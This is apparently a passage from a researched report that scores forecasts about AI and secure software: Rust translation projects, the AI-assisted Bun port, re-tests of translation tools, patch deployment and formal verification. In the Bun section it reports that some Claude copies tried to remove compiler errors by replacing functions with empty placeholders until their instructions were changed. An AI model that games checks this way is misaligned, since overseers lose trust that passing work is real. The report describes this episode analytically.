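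The argument is strong for research and much of software engineering, but weaker for exploits, which are easy to check. The same distinction seems to explain an error in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Its author had expected AI's 50% time horizon to be about four times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks, but later estimated about 20 times. A sceptic can therefore be right about ordinary office work but forecast much too slow progress in hacking. Patching, which is harder to check than an exploit, lies somewhere between the two.

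Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines what would count as powerful AI and gives it a probability of about 6% by that date, which makes the disagreement scoreable. Redwood's Brier score will be about 0.004 if powerful AI doesn't arrive by then and about 0.88 if it does.

*My AI Predictions for 2027* is less carefully worded. It predicts that by the end of 2027 "nothing particularly scary happens" and AI is "still not meaningfully self-improving". The first claim may be impossible to score, because people who read about the Hugging Face break-in disagree about how scary it was. METR's report already casts doubt on the second, but scoring it would require deciding how much self-improvement is meaningful.

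Forecasters who expected fast progress have also been wrong. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this forecast as mostly false, but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge.

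## Forecasts for secure coding, patching and rewriting

Forecasters have mostly predicted when AI will be able to attack software. Fewer have predicted when it will repair flaws or write code without them, and the most specific of these predictions is a project plan. In August 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposed using AI to translate 100 million lines of old code into Rust before 2030. Nine months later, one engineer used AI to translate a program of half a million lines into Rust in 11 days. This suggests the planned pace is achievable, but it is harder to tell whether the new code is correct and whether people will install it.

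### Why remove a whole class of flaw

A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, such as memory past the end of a list. In C and C++, programmers have to prevent these errors themselves. Rust's compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, rejects most code that contains a memory error.

Programmers can spend years finding memory errors one at a time. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. His team checked every change with a memory-error detector and fuzzed the program around the clock. Even so, in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) lists 13 crashes, memory leaks and similar bugs that the team fixed in one release, and he calls the list a small sample.

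How much rewriting could help depends on how many flaws are memory errors. The usual estimate for C and C++ code is about 70%. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (Bradley and Sastry, 2025), which sets out the plan, relies on this estimate and cites a 2020 blog post by the software engineer Alex Gaynor that collects figures from makers of large programs. Those programs may not be typical of the small, volunteer-run libraries that the plan is meant to help.

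The estimate has other limits. The essay's main text applies it to all vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, but a footnote applies it only to critical ones. The estimate leaves out flaws in code written in other languages, such as the 2021 Log4j vulnerability, which was in a Java library and was not a memory error. It also counts flaws rather than measuring harm, which depends on which flaws attackers use.

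The share of vulnerabilities that are memory errors can also change quickly. Bradley and Sastry note that in Android it fell from 76% to 24% in six years. If the number of other flaws stayed the same, the number of memory errors fell by about 90%, much more than their share did.

Suppose a C library has 100 vulnerabilities, 70 of them memory errors. A perfect translation into Rust would leave 30. Finding and fixing half of the vulnerabilities would leave 50, but fixing 80% would leave only 20. As AI gets better at finding flaws, rewriting old code therefore has less of an advantage. But after a rewrite, the Rust compiler will also reject most memory errors in code that developers add later, which searching for existing flaws can't do.

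### The Great Refactor as a forecast

Bradley and Sastry propose a non-profit organisation that would translate important open-source libraries into Rust, check the results and persuade developers to use them. It would cost $98.15 million over five years, or about $1 per line of code. Of this, $69.9 million would go to staff, $10 million to grants for maintainers and $5 million to AI services.

Bradley and Sastry give no probability of success, and meeting the target depends on someone funding the project. If nobody does, missing the 2030 target will be weak evidence about what AI could have done. The target is also ambiguous, because a line of code could count as "secured" when AI has translated it, when experts have checked it or when people use it. Bradley and Sastry want to measure adoption and effects on security as well as completed translations, which suggests that translation alone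 would not be enough.

Their main assumption about progress was that AI coding would keep improving so fast that "surprisingly little fundamental R&D effort" would be needed. They also thought translation was already good enough in 2025 that human review was the main bottleneck.

The second claim was generous at the time. On *CRUST-Bench*, which tests translation from C into safe Rust, OpenAI's o1 solved 15% of tasks on its first attempt and 37% after feedback from the compiler and tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 13% to 32%. Bradley and Sastry don't say how large a program AI could translate, but research systems from roughly that period translated standalone programs of hundreds to thousands of lines.

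The plan budgets for 15 Rust engineers to validate translations. If they split 100 million lines over five years, each would have to validate about 1.3 million lines a year, or roughly 6,000 per working day, which is too fast for anyone to review code carefully. The plan therefore relies on software for most of the checking. Bradley and Sastry argue that this can work, partly because AI models are often better at judging an answer than at producing one.

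They estimate that the project would save about $2 billion. They assume that a flaw costs $3,000 to fix, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, and that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million on average. A flaw then costs $27,000 on average:

$3,000 + 0.005 × $4,800,000 = $27,000

At $27,000 per memory error, saving $2 billion means avoiding about 74,000 errors, or one for every 1,350 lines translated. Most of the $27,000 comes from the assumption that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws. If they exploited only 0.1%, the saving would fall to about $580 million.

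### DARPA's TRACTOR programme

In July 2024, DARPA announced TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a research programme with a similar aim. It funds tools that combine language models with older methods of analysing code. DARPA (2024) said that recent advances such as language models might make a new class of solutions possible. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports a $5 million award to one team from four universities.

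DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* aims for Rust of the same quality and style as a skilled developer would write. This is a higher standard than code that works, but the goal has no date, so it is not a forecast of when tools will reach it.

The programme's own experts have been cautious. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) describes the tests that MIT Lincoln Laboratory built for the programme. It treats full automation as an aspiration and says human judgement remains essential. In keynote slides, Wallach (2026) says that fully rewriting old C software in Rust is still "too expensive", though good automatic translation would improve security immediately and permanently.

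The TRACTOR programme released 150 C programs for testing the teams' tools, along with an evaluation report. According to *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on another translator, the report gives failure rates for all the teams combined and doesn't show which tool failed on which program. A combined rate isn't enough to resolve a forecast about the best tool, because one excellent tool and several poor ones could produce the same rate as several average ones.

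### How Sumner ported Bun

The largest public test so far, the rewrite of Bun in Rust with AI, came from outside these programmes. Sumner had ruled out rewriting Bun by hand because he thought it would take a small team a year, during which they could not fix bugs or add features. Such estimates are often too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because developers keep adding features to the old version that must then be added to the new one. A much faster rewrite largely avoids this problem.

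In May 2026 Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, to port 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust. He wanted a close copy that his team would still recognise, and left design improvements for later.

Sumner first spent about three hours working with the model on a guide to expressing Zig patterns in Rust. The model then worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory, information that Rust requires. After a trial on three files, he ran the process on all 1,448, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others, which saw only the change, looked for reasons it was wrong.

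The first full version did not work, and at one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Some copies tried to remove the errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders, so Sumner changed their instructions. The port needed little human labour for its size, but Sumner monitored the work for most of the 11 days and stepped in when the process went wrong.

It cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per original line. At that rate, AI services for 100 million lines would cost about $31 million instead of the $5 million Bradley and Sastry budgeted, and the whole project would cost about $124 million. Their estimate of the total was therefore reasonable, although their budget for AI services was too low at 2026 prices.

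Their timetable also looks feasible. The target is about 187 times the length of Bun. At 11 days per program of Bun's size, one engineer would need about 2,050 days, an eighth of the working time the plan allows its 15 Rust engineers. In practice, many small libraries would take longer than a few large programs of the same total length, because each library has its own tests, maintainers and users.

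Sumner has an interest in presenting the port as a success, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. But an outsider, Willison (2026), confirmed that the port is in use by finding its source file names inside Claude Code, which Sumner says has used it since 17 June. On 19 July, Willison noted that the Rust version of Bun itself was still available only as a test release. The 11 days therefore cover only the time until Bun's tests passed and Sumner merged the code, and ordinary users had to wait much longer.

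### Bun's tests and its remaining unsafe code

Bun had unusually good tests. On one version of Linux, the suite made about 1.4 million checks in 60,624 tests. The tests are in TypeScript, so the team could run the same ones on the Zig and Rust versions. Sumner says the Rust version passed all of them on every platform before he merged it, and that nobody skipped or deleted any.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions, or things that had worked before and no longer did. The team has fixed all of them. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig, a rate that would produce around 3,500 over 100 million lines. Sumner published his count less than two months after the merge, so users may have found more since.

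One of these regressions shows how Rust can make software safer without making it correct. The model had copied an old mistake that let the program write just past the end of a list, and another error in the port made real projects more likely to trigger it. In Rust, the program stopped with an error instead of writing to the wrong memory. An attacker may still be able to use a crash to take a service down, but corrupted memory can let them take control.

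Rust can't give this protection everywhere. Programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe", which lets it do things the compiler can't check, such as calling a C library. Sumner counts about 27,000 lines in such blocks out of 780,000, which he rounds up to 4%. Most of the blocks (78%) are a single line long. Reviewers can now check these blocks first, which they couldn't do with the Zig version because it had no such marker.

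The model made memory errors in the Rust code. In one case, it passed memory to another library and released it while the library was still using it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but one of the reviewing copies caught the mistake. Since the merge, the team has put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review and acted on the findings. Sumner doesn't say how many vulnerabilities the reviews found, which would have helped show how secure the first version was.

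About a fifth of Bun's code was in C++ before the port, and Bun also includes C and C++ libraries such as SQLite and BoringSSL, which handles encryption. Sumner did not port these, so the project left out the kind of critical library that the Great Refactor mainly concerns.

Translating such libraries may be harder than their size suggests. Bradley and Sastry want to translate libraries that have few maintainers but enough tests to check the translation, and a library with few maintainers is less likely to have good tests. One of their examples is Dnsmasq, a networking program in many home routers, which had one main maintainer when researchers found serious flaws in it in 2017. Bun, by contrast, had a paid team, an engineer who knew the code and owners who wanted the change. Its port is strong evidence that AI can translate a large, well-tested program under expert supervision, but only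 weak evidence that AI can do this for neglected libraries.

### What translation tests miss

Passing tests is weaker evidence that code works when the model has used those same tests to correct it. In Bun's case, the copies of Claude revised the code until the test suite passed, so passing could no longer show how the program behaved in situations the tests did not cover, which is where the regressions occurred.

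Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, looked for this problem in academic translators. Among 34 systems that use language models, Hassnain found only one whose developers reported testing its check on translations known to be wrong. Hassnain re-tested all 11 systems for which both the C and the Rust had been released in a form others could run. He ran both versions on the same new inputs and compared every output, excluding cases where the C language doesn't define what should happen.

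All 11 systems had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 translations, and 93 of the defects caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. Of the 126 translations, 86 had passed the systems' own checks. In 81 of those 86 cases, the released check had never compared the original program with its translation on an input that exposed the fault.

The table shows the systems for which Hassnain tested at least 30 translations.

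| System | Translations tested | Faulty | Faulty ones that the system's own check accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 (16%) | 48 |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 (2%) | 0 |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 (24%) | 26 |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 (9%) | 1 |
| RustMap | 94 | 14 (15%) | 1 |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 (15%) | 5 |

ACTOR's translations are especially relevant because the C programs came from a DARPA test corpus. Of the 26 faulty translations that ACTOR had counted as correct, 14 differed from the original programs only in how they read numbers. For example, some Rust versions rejected a number with a space before it, which the C programs had accepted. Many users would never notice such a difference, but a program that depends on the old behaviour could fail.

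Other errors were more serious. A translated version of tail, a standard tool that prints the end of a file, printed three lines instead of three bytes. In another library, a function that should have added one character from a text added the whole text. That function is memory-safe, but a similar mistake in code that handles passwords could expose private data.

These percentages describe only the systems tested, which translated different kinds of code. Several date from 2024 or 2025, so they used weaker models than Sumner did. Hassnain could test only systems with public code. However, the re-tests caught only 20% to 91% of the bugs Hassnain planted, depending on the system, so the translations probably contain more faults than the table shows.

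Hassnain recommends checking translations on inputs that the model never saw while repairing its code. Bun's team has since done some of this by fuzzing every part of Bun that reads a file format or language. The fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes after 100 billion runs. The next section covers a stronger approach, which is to prove that the old and new programs behave alike.

### How often AI code is both correct and secure

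Correct code can be insecure, and code that does nothing useful can be perfectly secure. A fair measure therefore has to count the programs that pass both kinds of test. Separate scores are not enough to work this out. If a share *c* of programs is correct and a share *s* is secure, the share that is both lies between these limits:

c + s − 1 ≤ share that is both ≤ the smaller of c and s

If 80% of programs are correct and 70% are secure, between 50% and 70% could be both. If the two shares add up to less than 100%, the lower limit is zero. A forecast that "AI will write secure code 90% of the time" could therefore come true even if far fewer of its programs are both correct and secure.

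*CRUST-Bench* comes close to measuring correctness and security together, because a solution has to pass tests and be in safe Rust. But its best score, 37%, is from early 2025, and safe Rust rules out only some kinds of vulnerability. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on translating 2,653 C programs into Rust. Repeated repair raised the best model's success rate from 54% to 80%, but some classes of vulnerability in the C code survived in the Rust. At most 80% of the translations were therefore both successful and secure. The best model was GPT-4o, which was old by 2026, so newer models would probably do better.

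The security expert Bruce Schneier is much less precise about new code. In CSO's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), he writes that programs AI creates on demand are generally full of vulnerabilities. He blames the models, which learned from a lot of insecure code, and users who don't understand security. He expects models to improve, partly because AI that finds flaws can help train AI to avoid them.

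The Bun example suggests that how people use a model matters as much as the model itself. The model wrote memory errors, but another copy of it found them when Sumner gave that copy the sole task of looking. A user who accepted the first draft would get less secure code. Forecasters of secure coding should therefore specify whether they mean a single attempt or a process with review, just as forecasters of hacking should state a token budget.

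*PatchBench*, described earlier, is the best joint measure for patches. The leading agent stopped the reported crash 38 percentage points more often than it passed every check. If a company installed 1,000 of that agent's patches without further checks, about 380 would stop the original crash but fail some other test.

### Schneier's doubt about patching

Schneier published his essay on 2 April 2026, five days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He was not confident that AI would patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because a good patch often requires broader testing and a better understanding of the whole program. He expected patching to be hardest in old software, especially in connected devices that have no security team or can't receive updates. He was optimistic about new software, since developers could find and fix flaws before release.

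The best evidence against his doubt comes from *BountyBench* and the smart-contract tests described earlier, in which AI did much better at patching flaws than at finding them. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the systems also patched most of the planted flaws they found. Halstead and Righetti suggest that AI may get better at writing exploits and patches together, because both may depend on general coding ability.

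But these tests make patching easier than it usually is. The model is often given the flaw's location or a description of what is wrong, and a patch may pass even if a maintainer would reject it. *PatchBench* used stricter checks, and its results were closer to what Schneier expected. In practice, most of the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects still have no known patch, although Mozilla's well-staffed team fixed a large batch at once.

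Schneier seems to have been too pessimistic about whether AI can write a plausible patch for a known flaw, but so far he has been right that dependable patches would arrive more slowly than discoveries. His essay gives no date or measure, so nobody can score his forecast. A clearer version would forecast the share of confirmed AI-found flaws that have a released patch after 90 days, separately for companies and volunteer projects.

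### From a written patch to an installed one

A patch protects only the people who install it. Halstead and Righetti think AI will speed up installation less than it speeds up finding flaws, writing exploits or writing patches. In their view, installation rates depend more on policy decisions. Organisations often test an update before installing it because it might break something they rely on.

The figures they collected suggest that installation has become faster, though they come from different kinds of system.

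| Period | What the figure covers | Time to install or fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2014 | Half of users, several programs | 15 to 268 days, about 100 on average |
| 2008–2014 | 90% of users, several programs | 129 to 799 days |
| 2020 | 90% of patches, Windows 10 | About a week |
| 2021 | 80–90% of Windows patches | About a month |
| 2021 | 80% of Microsoft Exchange email servers | 10 days |
| 2021 | More than 92% of Exchange servers | 23 days |
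| 2017 and 2025 | Median time to resolve serious flaws found in penetration tests | 112 days, then 37 days |

The Exchange figures probably show faster patching than normal, because attackers were already exploiting the flaws and administrators knew it. Both Windows figures come from Microsoft, but they don't match closely. Halstead and Righetti conclude that 90% of patches for widely used software plausibly reach users within two weeks to three months. This is a rough estimate, because they found no comprehensive recent data.

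A simple model shows why the speed of installation matters to forecasts of AI patching. Suppose developers take *w* days to release a patch, and half of the remaining unpatched computers install it every *h* days. The average computer then stays vulnerable for:

w + h / ln 2 days

Project Zero's average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021 can stand for *w*. If AI cut it to one day, the effect would depend heavily on how fast people install patches:

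- If half of computers install the patch within 100 days, the average falls from 196 days to 145, or by 26%.
- If 90% install it within 30 days, the average falls from 65 days to 14, or by 78%.

The model leaves out an important difference between the two delays. Before a patch is released, a flaw is dangerous only if attackers have found it themselves, but afterwards they can study the patch to find the flaw. Mythos Preview quickly exploited newly patched Windows flaws, which suggests that the second delay is becoming more dangerous. Faster patch writing could make things worse for a while if many patches were released at once and administrators fell behind on installing them.

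Halstead and Righetti expect better AI models to raise the risk from worms for the first two weeks to three months after release, unless governments or companies speed up the installation of patches. They are less sure about later effects, but think defenders would plausibly start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as new software that developers have tested with AI replaces older versions. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, that would be between October 2026 and April 2027. This forecast is hard to test because Anthropic restricted access to the model, which delayed its use by most attackers and defenders.

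### Which steps have forecasts

People have forecast some of these steps in detail and others hardly at all.

| Step | Forecast | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write secure new code | No date in the surveys, panels or scenarios described earlier | AI can catch some of its own errors in review |
| Translate old code | 100 million lines before 2030, if funded (Bradley and Sastry) | Half a million lines in 11 days, with expert supervision (Sumner) |
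| Check translations | Automated checks will do most of the work; no separate date (Bradley and Sastry) | Checks accepted 86 faulty translations (Hassnain) |
| Get users to adopt translated libraries | Part of the 2030 plan, but with no target share of users | Anthropic ships the Bun port in Claude Code |
| Write reliable patches | Schneier doubts they will come as easily as discoveries; no date | 59.2% pass strict checks on hard flaws |
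| Install patches | AI will help less here than elsewhere; no date for faster installation (Halstead and Righetti) | Faster than in 2008–2014, but recent data are patchy |

The AI Impacts question about building a payment site came closest to covering the first step, but it did not include security. Forecasting panels could add security by asking when AI-written sites will pass both a functional test and an independent security test at a stated rate.

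Installation may be the easiest of the missing steps to forecast, because software makers can count how many computers have received an update. A panel could ask what share of Windows computers will install a critical patch within seven days in 2028. Resolving the question would require Microsoft to publish the figure every year.

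## Forecasts for software proved correct

A test shows that a program behaved correctly on the inputs somebody tried. *The Coming Need for Formal Specification* (2025) likens a test to an experiment, because an untried input could still reveal a bug. Formal verification uses proofs, which can cover every input, including the ones an attacker would choose. Few engineers have used it, because until recently people had to write the proofs by hand. Several researchers now predict that AI will make it common, though most of the predictions have no date. AI systems have become much better at writing proofs, but they often fail to state correctly what a program should do.

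### A small example

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, illustrate the method with a bank's ledger. The program has three functions: one creates an account, one checks whether an account exists, and one looks up a balance. A specification is a precise statement of what the program must do. One specification for the ledger is:

*For every account number and every ledger, if the account does not exist yet, its balance just after creation is 0.*

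A person or an AI then writes a proof that the functions satisfy this statement, and a program called a proof checker examines every step. If the creation function gives new customers a balance of 1, the statement is false and the checker will reject any attempted proof. If the function sets the balance to 0, the checker will accept a valid proof but still reject a faulty one, so a rejection doesn't show that the program is wrong.

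Proof checkers are small and follow fixed rules, so nobody has to trust the author of a proof. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

Dafny and Verus (a tool for Rust programs) use an automatic solver that needs only hints from the author. In Lean, Isabelle and Coq (now called Rocq), the author usually has to write out much more of the argument, which takes longer but allows more intricate proofs.

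### What a proof leaves out

Some terrible programs satisfy the ledger specification. A function could create the new account with a balance of 0 but also delete everyone else's money. The program could also report that every account already exists, so that the condition "if the account does not exist yet" is never met. To rule these out, the specification needs more statements, such as one saying that creating an account leaves all other balances unchanged.

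A real library shows the same problem. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean and proved it correct. *AI is rewriting the world's software. Who checks the math?* reproduces a central theorem, that compressing data smaller than about a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem does not cover a malformed file that an attacker wrote by hand, and a "compressor" that left its input unchanged could also satisfy it.

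*log who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to break the verified library. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then let Claude run 16 fuzzers overnight. In 105 million runs, the library's own code produced no memory errors. The tests found two bugs outside the proofs. One let a malicious file stop the program, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on and that the proofs assume is correct.

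A proof about software also doesn't cover the hardware it runs on. *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* gives the example of Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips that lets software corrupt data it has no permission to change. It also notes that the verified seL4 kernel keeps one program's data secret from another only if the processor allows no timing attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from how long operations take.

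### What proofs cost before AI

seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls their access to the machine. In 2009 it consisted of 8,700 lines of C. Kleppmann puts the cost of proving it correct at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code.

Other projects also took a lot of work. CompCert, a verified C compiler, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). *FM-Agent* (2026) says that FSCQ, a verified file system, took several researchers about a year and a half.

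Changing verified code takes still more work. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, reports that one new feature in seL4 required around a person-year of re-verification. He also quotes a 1979 critique by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who argued that verification had no future because real programs keep changing and a modified program may be as hard to verify as the original. Their forecast remained accurate for ordinary software for more than four decades.

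Kleppmann adds an economic reason. For most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and users bear much of the cost of bugs. He guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write proofs like those for seL4.

### What AI systems can prove

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave nine AI models formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof. The models usually had five attempts at each task.

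| Tool | Tasks solved by at least one model | Tasks solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) |

The better-known figures, in the first column, combine all nine models. Bursuc and colleagues also say that AI progress raised the success rate on an older Dafny benchmark from 68% to 96% in about a year. The 68% is for one model, but the 96% combines several. The best single model reached 89%, still a large gain.

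These tasks typically needed fewer than 100 lines of code. In a sample of the successes, the researchers judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from their sources.

Results in 2026 were much better. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to prove lemmas, the smaller theorems that make up a large proof. Most of the lemmas came from Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. The model could retry up to 30 times using the checker's error messages, and it proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's core, as well as 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries. It had no expert help, whereas Galois reported in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that an earlier version of Claude Code still needed a human "project manager". Earlier automatic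 systems had proved about 12–48% of the theorems they attempted, mostly on easier material.

Iris's developers had already written the definitions, stated each lemma and put them in a workable order. Their proofs are public, so the model may have learned some of them in training. Kan and colleagues also had the model prove 72 lemmas missing from an unfinished Lean version of Iris, but Coq proofs of the same results may have existed.

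Ye and colleagues set a harder test, in which agents had to write the code and find the intermediate lemmas themselves. Their benchmark has 43 projects and 2,705 specifications. GPT-5.5, the best of the models they tested, proved 87% of the specifications within 90 minutes per project but completed only 27 projects. Ten of the other 16 were not completed by any agent, even when Ye and colleagues supplied working code.

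The failures clustered in a few hard projects, where many specifications depended on the same missing idea. If they had been scattered at random, almost no project would have been complete, because the chance of proving all the specifications in a project with the average number, 63, would be about 0.87⁶³, or roughly 1 in 6,000. In the other agents' code-and-proof runs, specifications that needed no helper lemmas had a pass rate of 84%, compared with 51% for those that needed a chain of four or more.

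AI can also reduce the work of writing proofs like seL4's. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports a success rate of up to 77.6% on seL4 proofs, and that experts who worked with the AI spent 71.1% less effort on average writing proofs. The startup Theorem Labs makes a larger claim in *lf-lean*, that AI produced verified translations of 97% of 1,276 statements from a textbook. By the company's own estimate, the verification would take people 2.5 person-years. Textbook material is tidier than an operating system, though.

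The converted zlib is the clearest example of a useful program that AI both wrote and proved, but it is small compared with an operating system or compiler. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026) describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler had no proof of correctness, and the essay's answer to whether AI could supply one was "Not yet". CompCert has more than five lines of proof per line of compiler, so at that ratio the larger compiler would need over 500,000 lines of proof.

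### Whether progress in mathematics carries over

AI has made even more striking progress in proving mathematical theorems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) says the company wrote out its full results in Lean. If this skill transferred completely to proving programs correct, verified software should be close.

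The 2025 results suggested that skill at proving mathematics transferred poorly to proving software correct. Bursuc and colleagues report that one system had proved 78% of a set of past mathematics olympiad problems in Lean, while the nine models they tested solved only 27% of the Lean programming tasks between them. They think training on mathematics rather than code explains most of the low score. Ye and colleagues add that proofs about programs involve data structures and effects such as changes to memory, which most mathematical proofs do not.

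The later results look better, and they came from general coding agents rather than specialised theorem provers. Donaldson thinks writing a proof is more like programming than exhaustive search, which would explain why models that are good at code also became good at proofs.

AI's progress in mathematics probably helps least with choosing what to prove about software. Mathematicians had agreed on the Navier–Stokes question long before AI answered it. A company's payment system has no such agreed statement, so somebody must write one that covers everything the company cares about.

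### The predictions and their reasons

Kleppmann, a computer scientist, predicted on 8 December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He expected proofs to become much cheaper as AI took over writing them, and thought the process might be fully automated "in the next few years". He expected demand to grow because people would want a guarantee that AI-written code is correct without reviewing it themselves. He gave no date for mainstream use beyond the "foreseeable future", and suspected that culture would soon be a bigger obstacle than technology.

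Bursuc and colleagues imagined verification as a final step built into future compilers, but didn't say when this would happen. Their models solved 7.6% of tasks that used a new Lean feature for reasoning about step-by-step programs, and the researchers expected that rate to rise "significantly" over the next two years.

Public funders have also set goals. In May 2026 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) invited teams to use AI to build security-critical components that have machine-checked proofs and are good enough for real use. ARIA reasoned that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Donaldson works on one of the funded projects, Keystone, which aims to verify the software that runs language models for users. That software is a promising target because the model's weights and the preceding text define mathematically what it should compute. Donaldson gives no completion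 date for the project.

The Computing Community Consortium, which brings US researchers together to plan future work, held a workshop on AI and software. The workshop's report, *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), recommends developing models that generate code together with proofs, but gives no forecast of when such models will exist.

### Rewriting all the code

*Rewrite All the Code, All the Time*, an essay from August 2026, goes furthest, arguing that organisations should keep specifications and treat code as disposable. When someone discovers a new kind of attack, they would add a requirement and regenerate every program. The essay predicts that the tools will take "a few years" and that the cost will fall to that of a software subscription.

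The essay describes a hypothetical government that hires one contractor to write a specification and a rival to supply any program that meets it. The first contractor has to assume that the second will exploit every ambiguity. A specification good enough for this arrangement would also be safe to give to an untrusted AI. In the author's view, English would not be good enough, even inside a strict template. If a rule requires a vending machine to dispense a product "when payment equal to the cost is inserted", an AI could still misread what counts as payment.

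In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that language models can check programs too, and that although they make more mistakes than a proof checker, they can judge requirements that are hard to express in logic. The author accepted this for software where an occasional bug is tolerable. *FM-Agent* similarly uses AI reasoning to look for bugs in large systems. It finds many but can't guarantee that none remain.

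The author also claimed that economic pressure would make the world simpler and easier to specify as companies automated more of it. Another reader doubted this, arguing that the world is becoming more standardised in some ways but more convoluted in others, and that somebody has to maintain the standards. That reader still favoured formal specifications because they constrain an AI's output more tightly than English does.

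The essay explains convincingly why regenerating software without human review would require formal specifications. It gives less reason to expect the tools within a few years, especially since its author wants new computing systems designed for logic.

### Who writes the specifications

For *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real software problems and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on them. About a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test still had flaws. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share of problems it solved from 85% to 95%. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one.

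They report that only 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit. The true share may be below half, because they also report failure rates of 51% for solved problems and 92% for unsolved ones, though these figures may cover a different set of specifications. The usual fault was the one in the ledger example, where the specification constrains only part of the behaviour.

Even a correct specification did not give a complete guarantee. The original programs were in Python, so the researchers wrote a version of each fix in another language, proved that version correct, and used tests and AI auditors to check that it matched the Python. They also assumed that existing functions behaved as described.

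*Breaking Software Bottlenecks* is more optimistic. It points out that nearly all software shares some requirements, such as not crashing and not letting intruders tamper with data, so people don't have to write them again for each program. When AI replaces an existing system, the old system's behaviour provides much of the specification, and only new functions require many human decisions. Security benefits more than other goals because many of its requirements are universal. But the converted zlib still had a bug that let a malicious file stop it, because nobody had specified that this must not happen.

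### Upkeep and existing code

Proofs can break even when a program's behaviour has not changed. Donaldson cites reports from Amazon Web Services that small, seemingly unrelated edits made Dafny reject code it had previously accepted, and that this delayed deployments of one system. He thinks AI could repair such proofs automatically, which would weaken the 1979 argument considerably. Ye and colleagues leave maintenance to future benchmarks, so their results do not test this. Burns and colleagues worry that as developers write less code themselves, nobody will remember why a system works as it does.

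The cost of proving existing code shows how much automation the predictions require. If other code cost as much per line as seL4 and AI did a share *a* of the work, the human effort left would be:

person-years = 20 × (lines / 8,700) × (1 − *a*)

The Institute for Progress wants to translate 100 million lines of code into Rust. Proving that much code fully correct, as was done for seL4, would take about 230,000 person-years without AI. A 71% saving would leave 66,000. AI would have to do about 99.6% of the work to reduce the human effort to 1,000 person-years. Kleppmann's forecast therefore depends on near-complete automation, although proving only that code is free of memory errors should take far less work than proving full correctness.

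Writing new code together with its proof is often easier than verifying existing code. Ye and colleagues found that agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one in five cases. The agents then proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the original code, but the new programs were less efficient. Some teams verify code as engineers wrote it. Lean (2026), the project behind the Lean language, describes such an effort for SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library, which Microsoft has rewritten in Rust.

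### Which predictions can be scored

| Prediction | Deadline | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success with a new Lean feature rises "significantly" from 7.6% (Bursuc and colleagues) | September 2027 | Open; "significantly" has no threshold |
| AI writes proofs without expert guidance (Kleppmann) | "The next few years" from December 2025 | Achieved for many lemmas that people had stated; not for all whole projects |
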